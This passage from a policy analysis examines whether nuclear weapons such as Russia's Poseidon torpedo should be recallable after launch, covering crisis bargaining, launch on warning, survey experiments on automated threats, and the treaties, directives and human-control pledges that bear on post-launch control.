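| Interference by a third party | A blocked or false recall could look like the enemy's work | Possible mainly through tampering before launch | A false sign could also look like the enemy's work |

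## How recall changes decisions in a crisis

The most direct argument for recall is that it could help end a war. Horowitz and colleagues point out that if Russia launched a Poseidon it could not recall, its ability to negotiate peace would be seriously limited, because a nuclear strike would already be on its way during the talks. The run from the Barents Sea would take more than two days. A working recall link would let Russia stop the attack as part of a deal, but it could also make leaders more willing to launch.

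### The case for recall

The argument depends on five claims:

- The two governments could reach a settlement while the weapon is still travelling.
- A weapon that nobody can stop would make a settlement harder.
- A recall order would reach the weapon in time, and the weapon would obey it.
- The target country would believe that the attack had stopped.
- The target country would not strike in the meantime.

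Recall is most useful after a mistaken launch, or in a limited war that both sides still hope to end. After hundreds of missiles have landed, there may be no governments left to negotiate a settlement, and stopping a few torpedoes would change little. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that Russia would use a very large warhead against a land target in a limited war, because it would invite a similar reply. If they are right, Poseidon would seldom be under way in the wars where recall would help most. The main exceptions are a mistaken launch and an early launch meant as a threat, which Alberque described.

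A torpedo that Russia couldn't recall would probably make a settlement harder, though not impossible. Russia could tell the United States the torpedo's route and speed, so that the US Navy could try to sink it and people could leave the coast. But Russia would have to reveal how to find the weapon, and American leaders would have to keep to a ceasefire even if the torpedo got through and destroyed a city.

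Recall also gives the owner something to trade, since Russia could offer to stop the torpedo in return for a concession. But Russia might hold out for better terms until the torpedo had passed its last listening check and could no longer be recalled.

Of the five claims, the claim that the recall order would arrive is the weakest for a deep-running torpedo, because radio and sound are limited in the sea. Launching closer to the target doesn't help, because it leaves fewer chances to send a recall. Horowitz and colleagues note this drawback of a launch from near Bermuda, though it would also shorten the time that negotiations take place with a strike under way.

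### Whether the enemy would believe it

An owner has a reason to lie about a recall, since an enemy who believes the attack is over may relax its defenses. Frankel worried that a country could stage a conventional explosion that looked like the destruction of a missile but left the warhead intact and on course. He therefore considered detonating the warhead in space, at very low yield, so that X-ray detectors on satellites could confirm it was gone. This would be strong proof, but it would require a nuclear explosion during a nuclear crisis.

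A torpedo could offer better proof by surfacing and stopping where American ships could find and disable it. Verifying how many had been launched would be harder. If Russia announced that it had launched four Poseidons and four surfaced, the United States could not be sure that there was no fifth. It could work out an upper limit from the number of launch tubes on Russia's submarines, but only if it knew which tubes had been loaded.

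Russia might also prefer to keep a mistaken launch secret. Satellites would probably not detect the launch of a torpedo, so if the recall worked, the United States might never know. But if the recall failed, the United States would have lost hours it could have spent hunting for the torpedo or evacuating a city.

The claim that the target country would wait is stronger for torpedoes than for missiles. As Karas warned, a country that detects incoming missiles may launch its own before it can confirm a recall. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that torpedoes cannot hit inland targets such as command centres and strategic forces, so the United States could wait without losing its missile silos. Its submarines in coastal bases would be exposed, but with a day's warning at least some could put to sea.

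The United States might still interpret a Poseidon launch as the start of a larger attack. It might also attack the submarine that launched the torpedo, or the naval communications that Russia would need for the recall.

### A launch that is easier to order

A leader who thinks a launch can be reversed may order it earlier or on weaker evidence. Frankel acknowledged that a president might use recall to "play chicken", sending missiles towards an enemy and waiting for it to back down. He thought the previous 40 years gave little reason to consider this realistic. But that record is weak evidence, because no leader in those years had operational missiles with a recall device.

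In the earlier model, which uses invented numbers, recall on the worst link would stop seven of the ten attacks that leaders wanted to cancel in every 100 launches. Suppose that having the option also leads to extra launches, all of which leaders intend to recall. Since 30 percent of those recalls would fail, 23 extra launches would cause about seven attacks and cancel out the benefit.

| Recalls missed | Attacks prevented per 100 launches | Extra launches that would cancel the benefit |
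|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 | 23 |
| 21% | 7.9 | 38 |
| 4.8% | 9.5 | About 200 |
| 0.8% | 9.9 | About 1,200 |

A poor link is therefore dangerous if leaders trust it. A very good link allows many more extra launches before they cancel its benefit, but only if leaders call them back. If leaders let one in ten go ahead, about 92 extra launches would cancel the benefit of even the best link in the table. The model doesn't include the enemy's reaction, which could make each extra launch dangerous even when the recall works.

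### Launch on warning

The same disagreement applies to launch on warning, which is meant to save a country's missiles from destruction in their silos. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* cites an estimate that an American president would have at most 12 minutes to decide.

Frankel thought an enemy might doubt that leaders would make such a decision in so little time, and so might not be deterred. A recall device would give leaders about 20 more minutes, so they could launch some of their land-based missiles and continue to assess the warning. This would make the threat to launch more credible.

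Those extra minutes are especially valuable because the enemy's warheads should land during them. Suppose sensors indicate a Russian launch and the United States fires back 20 minutes later. With a flight time of 30 minutes each way, the Russian warheads should arrive at minute 30 and the American ones at minute 50. If nothing explodes at minute 30, American leaders have strong evidence of a false alarm and up to 20 minutes to stop their missiles.

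But Russia would have detected the American missiles soon after minute 20. If its leaders also had 12 minutes to decide, they would have to do so by about minute 33. The United States would then have only about three minutes after learning of its mistake to persuade Russia that it was stopping the attack. This deadline matters because Russia may also launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019) writes that Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest such a posture.

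American officials disagreed about launch on warning for decades. Harold Brown, a future defence secretary, argued in the early 1970s that being able to launch on warning would make a Soviet attack on American missile silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator known as a hawk, said that in an intense crisis the practice was "inexcusably dangerous". In 1979 William Odom, a White House military aide, argued that the warning systems were not good enough to show that the silos were under attack. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst had reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of long-range radar were false.

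The National Security Archive reports that the Reagan administration's policy was to leave Soviet planners uncertain about what the United States would do, without relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". A recall device might have suited that policy because it would have made a launch less final.

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), Garwin called the ability to launch under attack a valuable last resort in case submarines unexpectedly became vulnerable, but he did not defend a plan to depend on it. He hoped the Soviet Union had the same ability, because otherwise its leaders might feel they had to strike first. He would have preferred both sides to have forces that could survive an attack. His argument supports Frankel's claim that a credible threat to launch can deter, but it gives no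 reason to launch when leaders can safely wait.

Leaders can also gain time by delaying the launch. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) published a proposal called "decide under attack", which would let a president order a delayed response. Brown and Lewis go further and want the United States to plan to wait days or longer before retaliating with nuclear weapons. Neither proposal needs a link to a weapon in flight, though both need weapons, leaders and communications that survive the first attack.

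For Poseidon, delaying launch is often better than relying on recall. A hidden submarine does not have to fire its torpedoes within minutes to save them, and while they remain aboard, the government can call off the attack by contacting the submarine instead of a fast torpedo. Recall is more useful if the submarine is likely to be sunk or the torpedo has already left.

### What the bombers show

The history of crewed bombers is the best evidence of how nuclear powers behave when they can call back a weapon after launch. Around the end of the 1950s, US National Security Council planners listed recall as an important advantage of bombers. They expected enough warning of a Soviet bomber attack to get their own aircraft into the air, but doubted that the United States should launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone, according to the National Security Archive.

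The option to recall weapons made commanders readier to launch them. From 1958 through the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept part of its bomber force constantly in the air. No crew attacked by mistake, which suggests that a state can repeatedly launch recallable missions without starting a war. But the flights caused accidents. Brown and Lewis list B-52 crashes in Kentucky in 1959, North Carolina and California in 1961, and Spain in 1966. Strategic Air Command ended the patrols after several accidents.

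A torpedo launched on the same reasoning would be much more dangerous. Unlike the Fail Safe bombers, a torpedo meant for retaliation would probably carry on if it received no signal. Bomber crews also flew their missions often enough for commanders to learn how well the procedure worked, but a navy is unlikely to rehearse by sending armed nuclear torpedoes across an ocean.

An enemy can see on radar that bombers have taken off and, later, that they have turned back. A torpedo, by contrast, is supposed to stay hidden, so its owner can use it as a warning only by announcing the launch, and the enemy then has to take the owner's word for where it is.

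An uncrewed bomber would fall in between. Horowitz and colleagues note that uncrewed aircraft have already flown for 80 hours, and that nuclear-armed ones could stay near their targets as a signal for longer than crews could. Radio could reach them, and radar might show them turning back, but nobody aboard could turn them round if the link failed.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

An owner might also give up recall to make a threat more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the reasoning with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out may ruin the country that makes them. A government that could not back down might therefore have an advantage.

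In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it go. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation consists of software, so a state cannot easily show that it has given up control. If it gave up control without being able to show this, it would lose the ability to back down without gaining any advantage.

A missing recall link would be just as hard to prove. Russia could claim that Poseidon had no receiver while secretly keeping one, which would give it both the threat and a way out. The United States might therefore doubt the claim, even if inspectors found no antenna. It might find Poseidon's depth more convincing, because American engineers know that radio from shore cannot reach a torpedo at 1,000 metres. That gives them reason to think Russia would have little control over it there. But they could not rule out that it rises to receive radio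 signals or gets orders by sound.

Giving up recall removes any reason for the other side to make concessions after launch. If a fully autonomous torpedo is already heading for New York, the United States gains nothing by giving in, because Russia cannot stop the attack in return. In chicken, by contrast, the second driver can still avoid the crash by swerving. Before launch, giving up recall might make a threat more frightening, but it might also weaken the threat, since leaders may hesitate to order something they cannot reverse.

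A state may also automate to reassure its own leaders rather than to impress an enemy. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, which would make no sense if it was meant to frighten the United States. Horowitz and colleagues report that former Soviet officers said the aim was to assure Soviet leaders that retaliation was certain, so that they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. A torpedo that was sure to retaliate might calm leaders in a similar way, but Horowitz and colleagues expect Poseidon to add only marginally to Russia's confidence because it cannot threaten inland targets.

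### Testing automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested part of the commitment argument in three survey experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the opening version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of the threat, people kept control of the launch, while in the other a computer would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's action.

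The first experiment had 800 participants from the British public, and about 400 read each form of the explicit threat. After the opening version, 35 percent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 percent did. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

The second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public, used milder wording, without the earlier statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third used the same wording with 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom read both explicit threats in random order.

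Explicit threats worked better than the vague warning in all three experiments. The extra effect of automation was less consistent:

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use, automated compared with non-automated | Opposition to crossing the line, automated compared with non-automated |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher | Higher, with 20% strongly opposed instead of 10.9% |
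| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Higher, but not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 0.56 points higher, not statistically significant | 0.18 points higher on a seven-point scale |

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent under both explicit threats, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why Britain had backed down from an automated threat. The experiments do not show which explanation is right. The effect was modest, and even under the automated threat the MPs still leaned towards crossing the line, with an average opposition score of 3.0, below the midpoint of the scale.

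Automation also made the public more worried about accidents. In the first experiment, respondents rated the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch over 13 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. The MPs' estimates, 28.2 and 26.3 percent, did not differ significantly. Fear of an accident might make a threat more effective, but it also reflects a real downside for the state making the threat.

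These results provide little direct evidence about recall, because Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated launch. A person still decides whether to launch a fully autonomous torpedo, and its owner gives up control only after launch. Schwartz and Horowitz also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automated system was on. Proving that no person is in control would be difficult in a real crisis, so the effect could be smaller. To test recall, researchers would have to ask respondents what they would concede when facing a launched weapon that its owner can stop, and when facing one that its owner cannot.

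### Which states would choose autonomy

Horowitz and colleagues hypothesise that states unsure of their ability to retaliate will accept riskier autonomy, and Russia fits this pattern. Its leaders fear that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could together neutralise their nuclear force. Garwin wrote in 1997 that few Russian missile submarines were at sea and that Russia kept its vulnerable land-based missiles ready to launch on warning.

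Evidence from China also provides some support. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and that China is investing heavily in AI to recognise an attack sooner. But a system that advises commanders is very different from a weapon that accepts no orders. China has also joined the United States, Britain and France in commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

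The United States fits the hypothesis less well. Its generals have resisted uncrewed nuclear bombers, as the hypothesis predicts for a state with a secure force, but it adopted a launch-under-attack posture for its silo-based missiles even though its submarines at sea could survive a first strike. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* describes that posture as an "interim" measure still in effect 50 years later and gives low cost as its main advantage. A state can therefore accept a risky arrangement because it is cheap, even when the survival of its whole force does not depend on it.

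Fear of a coup could also lead a government to automate. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime that distrusts its officers might do so to keep control with a few trusted people. Such a regime might want to keep a recall link to stop a launch by disloyal officers.

A government's beliefs may matter more than the actual balance of forces. Horowitz and colleagues think that finding and destroying a whole fleet of missile submarines will remain extremely difficult, even with many underwater drones. But a government that believes its submarines are becoming easy to find may turn to automation anyway.

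Even if the hypothesis is right about autonomy in general, it does not clearly predict whether an insecure state would give up recall. Such a state has more to fear from a forged recall. But its warning systems may also be poor, as Garwin thought Russia's were in 1997. That would make a mistaken launch more likely and give the state a reason to keep the recall link.

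## What law and policy require after launch

No treaty in force clearly requires a state to be able to recall a nuclear weapon. The closest is a 1971 US–Soviet agreement on accidents. Most newer pledges on human control concern the decision to launch, so a government could keep them while using a fully autonomous torpedo, as long as a person ordered the launch.

### The 1971 Accidents Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Agreement on 30 September 1971, and it took effect that day. It has no end date, Russia inherited it, and neither government has publicly withdrawn. Article 2 applies to an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that could detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The country that owns the weapon must immediately notify the other side and "make every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it before it does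 damage.

The duty to stop the weapon continues after launch. Frankel complained that the US government had never deployed a way to stop one of its missiles in flight. He searched the archives of the Air Force and several contractors, and asked programme managers and former senior officials, but found no official study of control after launch. He also noticed that the US arms control agency had left the duty out of its summary of the agreement. A summary by PNND, an international network of parliamentarians working for nuclear disarmament, omits it too.

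It is less clear that the United States broke the agreement. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, said in 1980 that it created an obligation to make "every feasible effort" to prevent accidental nuclear war. Frankel thought a recall device was feasible, so on his reading the United States should have built one. A government lawyer could answer that Article 2 applies only once an accident has happened, and then requires the owner to use whatever means it already has. Elsewhere in the agreement, each side promises only the safeguards it considers necessary. The lawyer's reading fits the wording better, but it means the agreement requires almost nothing of the owner of a ballistic missile after launch, because nobody can stop the missile in the half hour available.

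The Article 2 duty has more practical effect for a torpedo that travels for days. If Poseidon has a recall link, Russia would have to use it after an accidental launch. Even without one, "every effort" could include helping the US Navy to find and sink the torpedo.

Article 2 has a large gap, however. If leaders order a launch because of a false warning, the launch is authorized and arguably not accidental. The article clearly doesn't cover a deliberate launch that leaders later regret. The agreement also requires advance notice of some missile launches towards the other country, but a torpedo may not count as a missile.

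### The 1907 rules on torpedoes and mines

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII regulates weapons that remain dangerous in the sea after their users lose control of them. Article 1, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their mark. It also forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them".

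The torpedo rule arguably applies to Poseidon, because the article covers torpedoes without limiting their size, range, engine or warhead. Its purpose, to protect other ships from live weapons adrift, applies even more strongly to a nuclear warhead. But the rule takes effect only after a miss, so it does not require the owner to be able to stop a torpedo on its way to the target. Designers could comply without any link by having the warhead disarm itself after a set time or beyond a set position. Even then, a disarmed torpedo with a damaged reactor might not count as harmless.

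The mine rule is closer to a rule for lost communication, because it requires the weapon to become harmless an hour after control ends. Applied to a Poseidon, it might require the torpedo to receive a signal from its owner every hour, which would leave it slow and exposed for a third of its journey. But a Poseidon steers itself to a target, while a drifting mine explodes when a ship touches it. The analogy fits a Poseidon left waiting in the ocean better, though that is still not a contact mine.

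Russia's absence from the convention is a bigger obstacle. The Dutch government's list of parties, Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, includes the United States, Britain, France and China but not Russia or North Korea. Under Article 7, the convention applies only if every country fighting in the war is a party, so it would not bind even the United States in a war with Russia.

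Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, might fill the gap. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907 but has influenced the customary law on sea mines. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare, includes a similar rule for torpedoes that have completed their run. Russia would therefore find it hard to defend a Poseidon that missed New York and stayed armed, but easier to defend the lack of a recall link.

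The 1971 Seabed Treaty, to which Russia is a party, bans placing nuclear weapons on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. That ban might cover a Poseidon waiting on the bottom, but American negotiators held that a vehicle able to navigate above the seabed counts as a ship even while it rests there. By that reasoning, Russia could park a Poseidon on the seabed if the torpedo could leave under its own power.

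### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is a useful example of how a detailed national policy handles a lost link. It applies only to American weapons, and the United States has no known equivalent of Poseidon.

The directive classifies weapons by who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A torpedo sent to a harbour that a person chose would therefore be semi-autonomous, even if it accepted no messages after launch. It would not need the special review required for most autonomous weapons, which three senior officials must approve before development and again before fielding.

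Both classes of weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits their commanders intend. If a weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. This rule would cover a torpedo that had strayed off course, if it could detect the error. It might not cover one that had lost contact, because commanders who expected two days of silence would see nothing wrong.

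The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure. It requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which could permit a fail-deadly rule. Another provision calls for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but it applies to AI capabilities, which a torpedo that follows fixed rules might not have. The directive does not apply to mines.

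If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact, the original 2012 directive barred it from attacking targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 version has no such rule, although Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the revision did not radically change the policy. Dropping the rule matters little for recall, because the rule would have let a torpedo continue to a target chosen before launch.

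A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive again by 3 September and review it yearly after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision cut testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

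### Pledges of human control

Several governments have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different stages.

| Pledge | What people must control | Does it reach past launch? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use | Possibly, because it includes ending use |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Unclear |
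| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorization act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | Unclear |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Unclear |

The American review comes closest to requiring recall because it mentions decisions to "terminate" nuclear use. But the United States made that pledge while its ballistic missiles had no recall device. It presumably meant that people would decide when to stop launching weapons, not that they could stop one in flight. Britain likewise promised in 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", although it cannot recall a Trident missile.

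The provision in the 2025 defence act is a statement of policy on AI in nuclear systems. A stricter bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that is not under meaningful human control. Senator Edward Markey and several House members introduced it in 2023, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would not have required any control after a person ordered the launch.

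The UN resolution has the broadest wording. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. A recall link is arguably one of those systems, so under the resolution a state that had one would have to keep people in charge of it. The resolution does not require states to build one, and it bars machines only from deciding to use nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

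The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained. Britain, France and the United States voted against a demand close to their own pledges. They may have objected more to UN oversight of their arsenals than to human control itself, but the resolution gained no support from the states that could carry it out.

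In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in general, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. India told a UN disarmament debate that month that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In early December, 75 states at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control of those weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

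### Russia's position

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, updated in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. It therefore requires a human decision before launch but contains no promise about what happens afterwards.

Russia has come closer to endorsing recall in UN talks on autonomous weapons. In its papers there, Russia argues that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and deactivate such a weapon. It also insists that each state should choose its own form of control. Russia's definition of an autonomous weapon system excludes ordnance, which normally includes torpedoes, so Russia could support deactivation in principle and still build Poseidon without a receiver.

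Russia's votes suggest that it does not want outside rules. In 2024 a broader resolution on military AI passed in committee by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations. The United States joined the opposition the following year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### After New START

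New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped deployed warheads at 1,550 and covered land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Poseidon was none of these, so Russia could have built any number of Poseidons without breaking the treaty. New START also did not require the weapons it covered to be recallable.

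New START's expiry in 2026 removed a forum for disputes about Poseidon. If either side believed that a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it could raise the question in the treaty's joint commission. A Russian foreign ministry official rejected that approach in November 2019, saying that the weapons Putin had presented in 2018 fell outside the treaty's categories, except for those that flew on ballistic paths. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so the commission was of little use well before the expiry.

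The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### What a recall requirement would have to specify

A new rule would first have to define the weapons it covered. Governments have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so travel time would be a better basis than autonomy. A rule for uncrewed nuclear vehicles that can travel for more than an hour would cover Poseidon, Burevestnik and Haeil, but also ordinary nuclear cruise missiles, including American ones. A six-hour threshold would exclude most of those cruise missiles. The threshold would have to apply to the longest journey a vehicle can make, or Russia could avoid the rule by launching close to the target's coast.

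The rule would also need a reliability standard. Suppose it required a 99 percent chance that a recall ordered at launch would get through, and the vehicle had a 30 percent chance of missing each message, as in the earlier model. The vehicle would need four independent chances to receive the order. It could easily get them on the 57-hour run from the Barents Sea. On the 10.7-hour run from near Bermuda, the torpedo would have to listen about every two and a half hours, and an order given halfway would have only two chances, which gives it a 91 percent chance of getting through.

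Negotiators would then have to agree on a lost-link rule, and Russia would probably refuse a fail-safe rule for a retaliatory weapon. They would also have to decide whether to allow Frankel's disable code, since an owner could use it to switch off recall minutes after launch.

Finally, the rule would have to specify whether the owner must announce the launch and how it proves that a recalled vehicle has stopped. The Accidents Agreement might be the simplest place to start. It already requires notification and an effort to stop the weapon, and Article 7 provides for amendments. The two governments could extend Article 2 to launches ordered by mistake and state that it applies to torpedoes.

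### Why it would be hard to verify

Inspectors can count missiles and launch tubes, but a working recall function depends largely on software. The owner could demonstrate it by launching an unarmed torpedo and recalling it in front of observers, but this would not show that the other torpedoes would respond to a recall.

Choosing the test vehicles at random would help. If Russia had ten Poseidons and had secretly disabled the receivers on five, a test of three would expose the cheating 92 percent of the time. If it had disabled only one, the chance would be 30 percent. But technicians might load different software within a few hours of the inspectors leaving, and the findings from months of inspection could then no longer apply.

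More intrusive checks would create a security risk. To confirm that a torpedo would receive a recall in wartime, inspectors would want to know its frequencies, listening times and depth. An enemy could use this information to jam the link or find the torpedo. The owner could keep the codes secret but would probably still refuse to reveal these details.

A limit on the number of vehicles would be easier to check, because each one needs a large launch tube on a submarine, and satellites can see the tubes when the submarine is in port. Inspectors could count the tubes without learning anything about the recall link, though they could not rule out spare vehicles in storage.
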